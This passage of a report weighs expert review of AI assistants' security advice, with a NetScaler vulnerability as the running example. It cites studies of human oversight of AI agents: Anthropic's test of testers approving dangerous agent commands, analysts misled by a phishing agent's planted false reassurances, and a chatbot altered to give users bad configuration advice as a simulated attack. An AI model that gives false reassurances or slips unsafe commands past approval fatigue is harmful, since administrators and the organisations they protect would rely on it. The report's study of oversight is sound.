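| Vendor's advisory | Which versions the vendor has fixed, and what it recommends | Whether the recommended steps are enough |
| Product documentation | What a setting is called and what it should do | Whether it works that way on the company's system |
| CVE record | Which flaw a number refers to | Whether unlisted versions are safe |
| National Vulnerability Database | How the record has changed, and NIST's analysis where it exists | Whether a flaw without analysis is minor |
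| CISA's exploited list | That attackers have used a flaw | That nobody has used an unlisted flaw |
| Machine-readable advisory | The publisher's statements, in a form software can process | Whether the company's settings expose it |
| The system itself | The installed version and current settings | Whether that version is safe |

**CISA's exploited list** is strong evidence of exploitation when a flaw is on it. CVE-2025-5777 was added on 10 July 2025, and the copy of the entry in GCVE, another vulnerability database, marks it as known to have been used in ransomware campaigns. But NHS England had already noted on 27 June that researchers suspected attacks, and Help Net Security's *Check for CitrixBleed 2 exploitation even if you patched quickly! (CVE-2025-5777)* relays security researcher Kevin Beaumont's statement that a ransomware group had been using the flaw since June. An assistant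 that checked only CISA's list in early July would have found no sign of exploitation.

The **National Vulnerability Database** has become less complete. NIST used to try to analyse every CVE, adding details such as a severity score and a list of affected products. Submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and NIST could not keep up even though it analysed nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. Since 15 April 2026, it has given priority to certain groups (NIST, 2026). These are flaws on CISA's list of exploited flaws, which NIST aims to process within one business day, and flaws in software that the federal government uses or that is designated as critical under federal policy (MeriTalk, 2026).

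NIST still lists all other CVEs but labels them "Lowest Priority - not scheduled for immediate enrichment". It has also moved its backlog of unanalysed entries from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category. An entry without a product list may therefore concern a serious flaw in software that the US government does not use. NIST acknowledges that its criteria may miss some high-impact flaws. Users can request an analysis by email.

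NIST no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the organisation that submitted the CVE has provided one, so the only score may come from the vendor of the faulty product. NIST now reanalyses a changed record only if it knows the change materially affects its earlier analysis. If a vendor corrects a description after six days, as Citrix did, the correction may appear next to an analysis of the original text, so the expert should compare the dates of the two.

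Machine-readable advisories let software do some of this checking. The Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF) is a standard format with separate labelled fields for products, versions, fixes and revisions. The Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) lets a supplier state whether a flaw affects a particular product. A product may be unaffected, for example, because it contains the faulty component but never uses it. A VEX statement can save an expert a long investigation, but the supplier cannot see how each customer has configured the product.

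The expert also has to interpret the revision history in such a file. NCSC-NL's *CVE-2025-7775* (2025), on another NetScaler flaw, has three revisions from its first 90 seconds, which created the entry, added a score, and changed the description and references. A tool that alerted the expert to every revision would send mostly irrelevant alerts, so it is more useful to alert them when the affected versions, the conditions or the recommended actions change.

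### When sources disagree, or the vendor is wrong or silent

Some disagreements between sources disappear when the expert checks what each one covers. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security gives higher build numbers than Citrix's first bulletin because its alert also covers CVE-2025-6543. Other disagreements make no practical difference. Citrix classifies CVE-2025-5777 as an out-of-bounds read and CISA as the use of an uninitialised variable, but an administrator would install the same update either way.

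The disagreement about sessions affects what the administrator should do, but counting sources is not a good way to resolve it. NHS England based its longer list on NCSC-NL's guidance, and NCSC-NL had taken the three extra kinds of session from a post on the DoublePulsar blog. Both authorities considered the advice sound, but they did not discover the problem independently.

A better approach is to compare the consequences of each possible mistake. Running the extra commands unnecessarily makes some staff log in again, but skipping them when they are needed may let an intruder keep access to the company's network. The company should therefore end all five kinds of session. The same reasoning applies to CVE-2025-6543. Shetty writes that upgrading is sufficient, but The Hacker News (2025) lists all five commands and describes NCSC-NL's advice to look for suspicious files and new accounts.

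When the stricter advice is expensive, such as replacing every appliance, the expert should ask for better evidence. A researcher's finding is more convincing if it names the versions tested and someone else has reproduced it. The expert can also ask the vendor's support team in writing. A claim that a flaw does not apply needs especially good evidence, because the company will probably stop looking once it accepts the claim.

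Vendors may also have no help to offer, for example when a product is unsupported or nobody has published the details of a flaw. Until better information arrives, the company should assume that the system is vulnerable, restrict who can reach it, and plan to replace it if no fix is likely. CISA's standard instruction for flaws on its list is similarly to follow the vendor's instructions, or to stop using the product if no mitigation is available. Citrix does not investigate break-ins for its customers, so a customer that finds signs of an intruder will need another investigator. The signs of attack that Citrix shares on request come only from cases it has analysed.

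### What software can do, and what needs a person

Software is good at lookups and comparisons. It can find each CVE number in an assistant's answer, fetch the record and the advisory, and show what has changed since the last saved copy. It can read the version from every appliance, search the configurations for the relevant commands, and compare the vendor's list of steps with the assistant's. It can also run test logins after an upgrade. NetScaler Console, Citrix's management tool, already identifies appliances with known flaws and can detect changes to their core files.

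These checks depend on accurate rules. A version check that doesn't account for branches and editions will confuse a patched FIPS build with an unpatched standard one. Tools that look for intruders can also give misleading results. Help Net Security reports watchTowr's warning that Citrix's script for detecting a compromise can flag suspicious processes on an appliance where it has found no compromise. Someone has to examine the result before the company wipes the appliance or ignores the alert.

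A person must also check answers that depend on facts outside the system. A session that moves to a new network address may belong to a thief, or to an employee who has left the office and connected from home. The log looks the same in both cases, but a phone call to the employee may settle it. Only someone who knows the organization can judge whether a test covers the ways its staff log in, or whether a hospital can manage without remote access for an hour. An expert must also decide which source to follow when sources conflict, and take responsibility for approving the change.

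Software should indicate when it cannot determine an answer. For the appliance in the branch office, a scanner should report that the CVE record has no specific entry for version 13.0, instead of marking that version safe. The expert would then know to open Citrix's bulletin, which lists the version as vulnerable in a short note.

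## How well reviewers catch mistakes

An expert who works through all nine steps should find most errors, but many reviewers do far less. The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that a reviewer recognises as wrong. In recent experiments, it ranged from about one in seven among people approving an agent's commands to about half among professional security analysts checking an AI tool's verdicts. Nobody in those experiments was reviewing a change to a system they knew, so the results are only a rough guide to how many errors an expert with the vendor's advisory and the company's own settings would catch.

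### Approving an agent's commands

Claude Code, a programming agent, long asked users for permission by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that so many requests led to approval fatigue, where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the whole plans that the agent presents.

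Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. To find out whether people would notice a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command appeared in place of an ordinary request. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after fifty or more requests.

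Fatigue could explain the decline, although testers who clicked quickly may also have been more likely to reach fifty requests. The study probably understates the care people take at work, since the testers' own projects were not at risk. Anthropic also had an interest in a low figure, because it was replacing the requests with an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. But even if people at work caught three times as many of the commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

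Some users respond to the volume of approval requests by turning them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and the files they handle, and attributes 105 of them partly to user review. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request gave too little information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

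*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to get work done rather than growing trust. A company should therefore not treat a long run of approvals as evidence that its assistant is reliable.

### Wrong verdicts shown to security analysts

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. In its review of earlier research, *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two effects of this bias: people follow incorrect advice, and they miss problems that the machine did not flag. The strength of the bias appears to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the outcome, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

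The most informative security experiment comes from Microsoft's *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025). In it, 167 professional analysts judged whether emails reported by Microsoft employees were malicious. A control group of 52 worked without AI. Another 56 saw the verdict of Microsoft's phishing agent with a short explanation, and a third group saw the emails in the agent's order without knowing the agent had set it.

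The agent had judged all the sample emails correctly, so Bono created errors by reversing some verdicts and attaching plausible explanations. Each analyst's queue of 25 emails included one attack that the agent called harmless and one harmless email that it called malicious. The table shows how often the analysts themselves decided wrongly:

| Agent's verdict | Wrong decisions by analysts who saw it | Wrong decisions by the control group |
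|---|---|---|
| "Not malicious", wrong | 46% | 17% |
| "Malicious", wrong | 54% | 48% |
| "Not malicious", correct | 14% | 35% |
| "Malicious", correct | 12% | 18% |

Analysts who saw the agent wrongly call an email safe missed the attack far more often than those who judged it without the agent's verdict. Neither false nor correct alarms made a statistically significant difference. Bono reasonably concludes that the analysts did not automatically accept the agent's "malicious" verdicts, but they still accepted more than half of the false ones.

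The control group caught more attacks partly because it raised the alarm more readily, calling even 35% of the correctly cleared emails malicious. A measure called d′ describes how well people tell malicious emails from harmless ones, regardless of how readily they raise the alarm, with 0 meaning chance. Bono's percentages give a d′ of about 1.3 for the control group and 1.2 for analysts who saw a "not malicious" verdict. The verdict seems to have made analysts much less suspicious but only slightly worse at telling the emails apart.

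The 46% is about 26 people, each of whom saw one such error, and Microsoft was testing its own product. Judging an email is also simpler than judging a configuration change. Still, the result is a reason for caution about advice to do nothing. If an assistant says that an old NetScaler appliance is unaffected, the administrator has no command to inspect and little reason to open the advisory.

Analysts do overrule AI tools in daily work. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI companion in a security operations centre, where staff monitor an organisation for attacks. The companion's verdicts matched the analysts' on 72 tickets and directly conflicted on seven. In all seven, it had drafted "malicious" and the analyst closed the ticket as benign.

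One of the seven disagreements was a clear AI error. The alert linked to a known malware sample as background documentation, and the companion wrote as though the sample had been on the affected computer. The analyst was not misled. The other six were judgement calls. We can't calculate a catch rate from the disagreements because some of the 72 matching verdicts may also have been wrong. In none of the seven did an analyst reject a reassurance from the companion. Bono's analysts missed false reassurances more often once they had seen the agent's verdict.

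### Following bad configuration advice

Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025), in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, tested advice closer to the kind an administrator receives. They asked 15 people who were not security professionals to set up a work laptop with a chatbot's help. The chatbot gave good advice on three tasks, then bad advice on two. It might recommend a password of three or four characters, several antivirus programs running at once, or no screen lock. The researchers had altered the chatbot to imitate an attack, but users would face the same problem if the bad advice were accidental.

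Eight people followed all the bad advice and four followed some of it. Familiarity with the subject helped people recognize bad advice. Five of the six who received bad advice about the screen lock distrusted it, compared with two of six for antivirus software. Distrust did not always stop people from following the advice. One participant doubted the firewall instructions but wrote, "I have no experience with firewall configuration, so I followed the instructions".

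The participants noticed when the chatbot's menu directions were wrong, and trusted it less afterwards. When the directions were correct, they were more willing to trust its advice on subjects they did not understand. But a model can give correct directions to a setting and still recommend the wrong value for it. The participants had no internet access, so the experiment measured how well non-experts judge an answer by reading it. Fifteen people are too few to estimate precisely how often non-experts catch mistakes this way.

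### Experience, time pressure and loss of skill

Experience reduces automation bias but does not remove it, at least in medicine, where the comparison is clearer than in any of the security studies. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

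When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Among very experienced radiologists it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The experiment also illustrates anchoring, in which people start from the first answer they see and adjust it too little. Unlike a radiologist, a network engineer reviewing a firewall rule can often test it, but the engineer has also seen the proposed answer before starting to think.

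Even on easy tasks, some people follow wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the United States Military Academy with members of the public on identification tasks. When the AI gave incorrect advice on an easy item, the predicted chance of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. The comparison cannot show whether training caused the difference or whether the academy attracts people who are already more careful.

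People may also overestimate their ability. *Insecure by design?*, by Glas, Nirschl and colleagues, cites interviews in which developers were highly confident that they could catch security flaws in AI output, but their performance did not match their confidence.

There is less evidence on time pressure. Security staff surveyed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) were more concerned about over-reliance on language models than about hallucination. The paper proposes an experiment in which junior and senior analysts would sort alerts under time pressure, with and without a model. Rushed reviewers probably miss more mistakes, but it is unknown how many more they miss in security advice.

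An engineer who approves an assistant's firewall rules for years without writing any might become worse at spotting a bad one. Short-term evidence points the other way, since people in *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025) who began security tasks with a language model did better on later tasks without it. Some participants also abandoned correct answers for the model's confidently wrong ones. Neither finding shows what happens after years of use, when a company may also have fewer junior staff learning the work by doing it.

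### The 2025 focus-group study

Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, studied whether a person's character affects how well they use a language model. They ran two focus groups of master's students with backgrounds in cybersecurity. Eleven students worked unaided, and ten could use any language model. Both groups completed six tasks, two at each of three difficulty levels, on subjects such as phishing, passwords, suspicious logins and log files.

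The students with a model generally did better on the easy and medium tasks. On five phishing questions, the paper reports accuracy of 64% to 100% for the unaided group and 88% to 100% for the group with a model. It also reports that only 18% of the unaided group (two of eleven people) correctly recognised one harmless message, which contradicts the 64% minimum. The figure for the group with a model on that message was 88%, which is impossible if all ten people answered, so perhaps only eight did.

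The advantage was less consistent on hard tasks. Several students with a model chose the wrong defence when the right one was sharing threat intelligence. They also often recommended redundancy (spare systems that keep a service running) against threats it does little to stop. Over-reliance on the model could explain these mistakes, but so could the difficulty of the questions. The study can't show what share of the models' errors students caught, because the researchers planted no errors in the models' answers and some students chose not to use a model on some tasks.

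Its main claim is about resilience, the ability to recover from stress. Each student rated six statements from 1 to 5, for a total between 6 and 30. In the group with a model, resilience and overall accuracy had a correlation of 0.86, where 1 is perfect. The correlation in the unaided group was 0.49, which could easily have arisen by chance in a group that small. Pekaric and colleagues suggest that resilient people get more out of language models, while others risk relying on them too much.

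The data are too limited to support that conclusion. Resilience scores in the group with a model had a standard deviation (typical distance from the average) of only 0.88 points, so the strong correlation depends on very small differences between ten people. The paper's discussion says resilient students with a model did better at every level of difficulty, but its table shows no significant link on hard tasks (correlation 0.26, p = 0.475).

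The groups also differed in average age (31 versus 27), and the researchers recruited whoever was convenient and suitable. They describe the work as exploratory and acknowledge that it cannot establish causes. The study justifies a larger experiment with working professionals and known errors, but it does not justify a company choosing reviewers by their resilience scores.

### When the model knows more than the reviewer

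Review can also make advice worse. A reviewer who knows less than the model will sometimes reject a correct recommendation, and if the model is nearly always right, those rejections may do more harm than the reviewer prevents.

Current evaluations strengthen this objection. *SIR-Bench* (2026) tested an AI agent on 794 security alerts. The agent recognised 97.1% of the real attacks and dismissed 73.4% of the false alarms. According to the paper, mid-level analysts typically recognise 85–90% of real attacks and dismiss 70–80% of false alarms. Those human figures come from general operational data on analysts working under time pressure, not from the same alerts. Anthropic's test did use the same commands for its human testers and its automated check. The check blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers blocked only six that the check had allowed.

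Broader research on combining people and AI supports the objection. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments in a 2024 meta-analysis and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions, as review does. When people alone did better than the AI alone, the combination tended to do better than either.

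A later medical trial is a little more encouraging. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 clinicians a version of GPT-4 designed for collaboration. Their diagnostic scores rose from 75% with conventional resources to 82% or 85%, depending on whether the clinician or the AI gave an opinion first. The AI alone scored 90% in the paper's abstract and 87% in its results section. The difference between the AI alone and clinicians working with it was not statistically significant, so the clinicians did not clearly make the AI's answers worse, but they did not improve them.

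Bono's figures show that reviewers can do more harm than good. He told the analysts that the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were right 95% of the time, so 50 out of 1,000 would be wrong. At the rates in his experiment, analysts would catch 27 of those 50 errors and wrongly overrule 133 of the 950 correct verdicts. The experiment awarded four points for recognising an attack and one for clearing a harmless email, so review would gain 108 points but lose 133. If the agent were right 99% of the time, analysts would catch about five errors and overrule about 139 correct verdicts. Bono recommends leaving these verdicts unreviewed.

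The stakes in reviewing high-impact advice differ from those in reviewing a queue of emails. Wrongly rejecting a change to an identity provider's access policy usually causes a delay, while approving a bad one can do far more damage. But rejection isn't always safer, because rejecting an urgent patch leaves a known flaw open.

Reviewers can catch mistakes by using information the model lacks. *New Myths for Old* (2026), an opinion piece from CERIAS, Purdue University's security research centre, gives the example of a program that mishandles the length of its input. The fault may be harmless if another component has already checked the input, and serious if anyone on the internet can reach it. A reviewer needs to know how the company has deployed the program to tell which is the case.

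In the NetScaler example, a model's advice might draw on far more knowledge of the product than anyone at the company has. It would still not account for the branch office running version 13.0, or for the custom script that half the staff use to log in, which the new build may break. The reviewer can read the version from the appliance and try the script on the standby appliance, and a failed test login is good evidence against the advice however expert the model is.

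This reply covers advice for the wrong version, settings that don't apply, changes that would cut people off, and harm that depends on how the organisation works, but not mistakes in general technical reasoning. If a model writes a patch that closes one route to a flaw and leaves another open, knowing the company's network will not help a reviewer find the second route. 1Password's claim that reviewing a patch takes as much understanding as writing one applies here. Local knowledge also will not help a reviewer notice a missing step that neither they nor the model has heard of, or an error in the vendor's own advisory.

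The reviewer's advantage also shrinks as companies give assistants more access. An assistant that can read every configuration will have the information about version 13.0, but it may still lack facts that nobody has written down, such as how long a hospital ward can manage without remote access. To catch faults in the model's technical reasoning, the company needs a specialist who is at least as good as the model on that subject, or a test that can expose the fault.

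A sensible rule for a reviewer who knows less than the model is to reject advice only for a reason that someone else can check, such as a sentence in the advisory, a setting on the device or a test result. A reviewer who has only a bad feeling should pass the case to another expert. Without this rule, reviewers may reject good advice because it is unfamiliar.

### Measures that may raise the catch rate

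According to research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool*, reviewers are less likely to over-rely on an AI if they decide before seeing its answer, because this keeps them from anchoring on a wrong recommendation. Everett and colleagues tested both orders in a trial with clinicians and found no significant difference in overall scores. However, clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first did 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who decided first.

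That result doesn't refute the earlier research. The AI in the trial was usually right and the researchers planted no errors, so seeing its answer first would tend to help. The trial was also too small to reliably detect a difference of a few points. For high-impact security advice, where review is meant to catch the rare bad answer, deciding before seeing the AI's answer still seems worthwhile. Before reading the assistant's plan, an engineer could note just which version needs the fix, which settings matter and what must happen after the upgrade.

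The engineer should not show their notes to the assistant before it answers, because it may simply repeat them. In a sample of cases from the trial, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the AI had been given them first, and 3% of the time when it had not.

No trial directly shows that reviewers catch more mistakes when they check security advice claim by claim. Explanations reduce over-reliance when checking an answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone, which supports the approach indirectly. A claim with a link to the right paragraph of an advisory is easy to check, unlike a page of fluent reasoning, and explanations can even increase over-reliance. Claude Code users are more willing to reject plans than single commands. This may mean that people review better when they can see the purpose of a change, but plans also contain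 more to disagree with. Checking claim by claim can still miss steps that the advice leaves out.

Planting errors is a good way to measure a catch rate. Bono and Anthropic both did it, and a company can do the same by occasionally inserting a known mistake into the review queue. There is no good evidence that doing this makes security reviewers more vigilant afterwards. The measured rate will also be imprecise, because few errors will be planted. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted errors, the measured rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 88%.

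The planted advice must not reach a live system. Anthropic's test changed only the text on the screen, so approving the dangerous command did not run it. A company should also plant false reassurances, such as a claim that a vulnerable appliance is safe. Bono's analysts made this kind of error much more often when they saw the agent's verdict, and a test with only alarming commands would not measure it. Managers should use the results to improve the process rather than to punish reviewers, because reviewers who expect punishment for a miss may start rejecting everything.

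The main evidence for limiting workload is the drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test. Glas and colleagues also warn that the volume of AI-generated code can overwhelm manual review. Companies can reduce the number of requests people have to review. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that running commands in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where they can do little damage, cut Claude Code's requests by 84%. This works only if the company has configured the sandbox correctly. Nobody has established how many security recommendations a person can review in a day before the catch rate falls, so a company would have to test this by planting its own errors.

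A second reviewer helps most if the two make different mistakes. Two people who each catch 54% of errors independently would together catch about 79%, since both would miss only 46% of 46%. In practice, reviewers tend to miss the same hard errors. Anthropic's automated check missed 116 dangerous commands. The testers caught six of these, but would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's. Adding the testers to the automated check would have raised its catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

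There is no comparable trial of two human experts reviewing security advice. The nearest evidence is again medical and uses models for the second opinion. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians worked through six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations. The recommendations for three cases contained deliberate errors, a far higher share than a reviewer would normally meet. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings from three different models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning.

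The trial tested both signals together, so the traffic light's own contribution is unknown. For security advice, such a signal would be weakest on questions that every model gets wrong, such as the HelpBench questions that all 18 models missed. A human second reviewer should therefore use different evidence from the first, for example by reading the appliance's configuration while the first reads the advisory. Each should record a decision before seeing the other's, because a respected colleague's approval can anchor a reviewer as strongly as the assistant's answer.

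## When review is worth its cost and delay

Expert review takes an expert's time, and the system may stay exposed until the review is finished. A company has to decide when preventing mistakes is worth that time and exposure.

### Costs and benefits

Review pays when

p × s × L > c + D + (1 − p) × f × B

The left side is the expected loss that review prevents, where p is the chance that the advice is wrong, s is the catch rate, and L is the loss if someone applies wrong advice. The right side is the expected cost of review. The expert's time costs c, and D is the expected loss from leaving the system as it is during the review. In the last term, f is the chance that the reviewer rejects advice that is right, and B is the resulting loss.

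Suppose an assistant recommends a change to a company's remote-access gateway to close a newly published flaw. The figures here are invented. The advice has a 10% chance of being wrong, and a mistake would cost $500,000. The reviewer charges $600, catches 60% of mistakes and never rejects good advice (f = 0). Review prevents an expected loss of 10% × 60% × $500,000, or $30,000, which is fifty times the reviewer's fee.

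The cost of delay can reverse this result. Suppose a breach would cost $1 million and the review takes a day. If the chance of a successful attack is 1% a day, the expected cost of waiting is $10,000 and review is still worthwhile. At 5% a day, it is $50,000, which is more than the loss that review prevents.

The company should then try to speed up the review before giving up on it. Cutting it to four hours reduces the cost of delay at the 5% risk to about $8,300, so review is worth its cost again. A hurried reviewer may catch fewer mistakes, but the four-hour review is still worth its cost unless the catch rate falls from 60% to below about 18%.

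If a mistake would cost only $2,000, review prevents an expected loss of $120, which doesn't justify a $600 fee even when waiting costs nothing. Most low-impact advice should therefore go unreviewed. A new access policy for contractors who start next month may be serious but not urgent. When delay costs nothing and a mistake could cost $500,000, review is worth the fee if the advice has more than a 0.2% chance of being wrong.

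### Uncertain inputs

The table changes the invented example a little at a time, starting from a one-day review at a daily risk of 1%:

| Change to the example | Loss prevented | Cost of review | Does review pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $30,000 | $10,600 | Yes |
| Chance of wrong advice is 3% | $9,000 | $10,600 | No |
| Catch rate is 14% | $7,000 | $10,600 | No |
| Loss from a mistake is $100,000 | $6,000 | $10,600 | No |
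| Daily risk is 0.1% | $30,000 | $1,600 | Yes |
| Daily risk is 5% | $30,000 | $50,600 | No |
| Daily risk is 5%, review takes four hours | $30,000 | $8,900 | Yes |
| Reviewer rejects 14% of good advice, at $70,000 each time | $30,000 | $19,400 | Yes |

The reviewer's fee is the only input that most companies know well. Measured error rates come mostly from home users' questions and a few difficult patches, so they are a poor guide to the error rate on the next firewall question. The measured share of errors that reviewers catch ranges from about one in seven to about half, and using the lower figure reverses the result in the example.

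A company that doesn't know one of the figures can still decide by working out what value would change the decision. In the original example, review is worthwhile if the advice has more than a 3.5% chance of being wrong. An administrator may not know whether the true chance is 8% or 15%, but both justify review.

An average catch rate can also be misleading if reviewers are worse at catching the costliest mistakes. Suppose the 10% chance of a mistake is a 9% chance of a $50,000 lockout and a 1% chance of a $4.55 million data leak. The average loss per mistake is still $500,000. If the reviewer catches 65% of the lockouts but only 15% of the leaks, the overall catch rate is still 60%. But review now prevents an expected loss of only $9,750, not $30,000, and a one-day review no longer pays. A company should therefore measure its reviewers' catch rate for each kind of mistake.

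False rejections matter most when the advice is urgent. The 14% in the table is the rate at which Bono's security analysts overruled correct reassurances about email. The $70,000 is roughly the cost of leaving the flaw open for another week at a 1% daily risk. At a 5% daily risk, that week would cost about $300,000, and false rejections alone would cost more than the losses review prevents. A reviewer who rejects an urgent fix should therefore recommend another way to protect the system the same day.

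### How soon attackers use a new flaw

The daily risk is the hardest input to estimate. It depends on whether attackers are using the flaw and, if so, how likely they are to reach this company on a given day. Public data help mainly with the first part.

Attackers never use most flaws, as far as anyone can tell. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) tracked flaws published between January 2024 and March 2026. By late October 2026, public catalogues had evidence of attacks on between 1.4% and 2.4% of them, depending on the group of vendors. The highest rate was for 13 large American organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Cisco. Attackers were already using 57% of those organisations' exploited flaws on the day the flaws were published.

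These figures suggest that the cost of delay varies widely between flaws. Suppose attackers who are using a flaw have a 5% chance of breaking into the company each day (another invented figure). If the company knows only that the flaw is in one of those large vendors' products, the chance that attackers use it within 90 days is 1.8%. A day's delay then costs about $900 at most, and a one-day review is clearly worth it. If the company knows that attackers are already using the flaw, the same delay costs $50,000.

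Measurements of how quickly attacks begin differ greatly. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, a study for Luxembourg's incident response centre, CIRCL, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) examined 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) compares data from the EU's vulnerability database with a dataset called the Zero Day Clock. VulnCheck, a security company, keeps its own list of exploited flaws.

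| Source | Measured interval | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mosk, 13 large organisations | Publication to first public evidence of attacks | Median 0 days |
| *Certifying Ghosts*, EU data | Publication to exploitation, for flaws from 2024–2026 | Medians of 3–11 days, depending on severity |
| VulnCheck | Publication to listing as exploited, first half of 2026 | Median 80 days |
| Bonhomme and Dulaunoy | Publication to first evidence of attacks, where the evidence came later | Median 298 days |
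| *Certifying Ghosts*, Zero Day Clock | Publication to first public exploit, part of 2026 | Mean of about 3 hours |

The 298-day median is probably much too long. Nearly two-thirds of the exploitation dates that Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found are only the dates when a catalogue listed the flaw, and attackers may have started months earlier. The median also leaves out 69 flaws with evidence of attacks before publication.

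The three-hour figure measures the time until someone publishes code that exploits the flaw, often as a researcher's demonstration, so it is too short to use as the time until an attack. Mosk notes that many flaws with public exploit code are never attacked. Delays for recent flaws also look shorter than they really are, because a flaw published in June 2026 cannot show a one-year delay in data from 1 July. The EU figures for recent flaws have the same problem, though less severely.

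Security vendors describe the trend in stronger terms. Rapid7 (2026) says that attackers now exploit flaws within days of disclosure, and Check Point says that they often have a working exploit within hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI used to help plan the break-in, now it’s doing the break-in*. Both companies sell protection against such attacks. VulnCheck has a similar interest, but its data are more mixed. The median time to listing fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, but the share of listed flaws that attackers used on or before publication day also fell, from 28.9% to 23.4%.

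AI is also helping vendors find flaws. In spring 2026, Anthropic gave the 13 organisations in Mosk's study early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding flaws. They then published more than twice as many as Mosk would have expected from the trend at Chinese technology companies. The number that attackers exploited did not clearly change, although a moderate rise or fall is consistent with the data. Administrators therefore have many more fixes to install, but there is no clear sign so far that more of them are urgent.

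A company should estimate the daily risk from current evidence of attacks, not from an average time to exploitation. Severity scores are a poor substitute because attackers exploited severe and minor flaws at about the same speed in the recent EU data. Forecasts can also miss urgent cases. Of the flaws that attackers exploited within a day, 42% had a predicted probability of exploitation below 10%.

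### How much time official deadlines leave

Official deadlines for the most urgent flaws leave time for a short review. In June 2026, CISA (2026) ordered US federal agencies to rank flaws by four criteria: whether the system is exposed to the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. The most dangerous flaws have a three-day deadline. Reports differ on which flaws qualify. Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026) says meeting three of the criteria is enough, but CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* says the deadline applies to flaws that meet all four.

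Agencies can meet the deadline by installing a patch, disabling the vulnerable system or taking it off the internet, according to Satter (2026), in *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise*. CISA chose three days over 24 hours because it thought agencies could meet the longer deadline. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, said on LinkedIn that he was "dubious" even about three days, Federal News Network reports.

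India's national cyber security agency, CERT-In, expects organisations to contain or fix known exploited flaws on internet-facing and other vital systems within 12 hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *India's CERT-In Sets 12-Hour Patch Deadline for Exposed Flaws*. The law firm Khaitan & Co (2026) notes that CERT-In's document has no statutory rule-making power behind it. A four-hour review would use a third of CERT-In's 12 hours but only about 6% of CISA's three days.

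Review is rarely the main reason that a known flaw stays unfixed. A Verizon report, cited by CISA officials in CyberScoop, found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's exploited list in 2025. The median time for a full fix was 43 days. Skipping a four-hour review would barely shorten that, but finding every affected machine sooner might shorten it by days.

### What to do in an emergency

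The company should decide in advance what counts as an emergency. A reasonable definition is that attackers are using the flaw or have entered the network, and can reach one of the company's important systems. Without a definition, staff will call a change an emergency whenever review is inconvenient. CISA found that only 1% of the flaws at one agency needed action within three days and that more than 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. If a fifth of a company's changes are treated as emergencies, its definition is probably too broad.

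The administrator should first contain the problem, within minutes, with a step that is easy to reverse, such as closing the gateway to outside traffic or disconnecting one infected laptop. Speed matters most during an active attack. Hammar and colleagues note that a few minutes' delay can be enough for ransomware, which encrypts files so that criminals can demand payment, to lock systems or spread.

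An expert should have approved this step in advance. If the administrator instead gets it from the assistant's answer during the attack, the company is again following unreviewed advice. The approval should specify the system, the exact command or switch, who may use it and how to undo it. It should also include an instruction to leave the machine running and keep its logs, because restarting it can erase evidence in memory.

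If blocking outside traffic in the gateway example cuts the daily risk from 5% to 0.5%, the expected loss from an attack during a four-hour review falls from about $8,300 to about $830. Blocking the traffic is therefore worthwhile if four hours without remote access costs the company less than about $7,500.

**Ask the on-call expert for a short check.** The expert won't have time for a full review, but can answer the questions that would change the decision:

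- Does the vendor's current advisory cover the installed version?
- Does the proposed change match the advisory?
- Could it cut off users or destroy evidence?
- How will the administrator reverse it?

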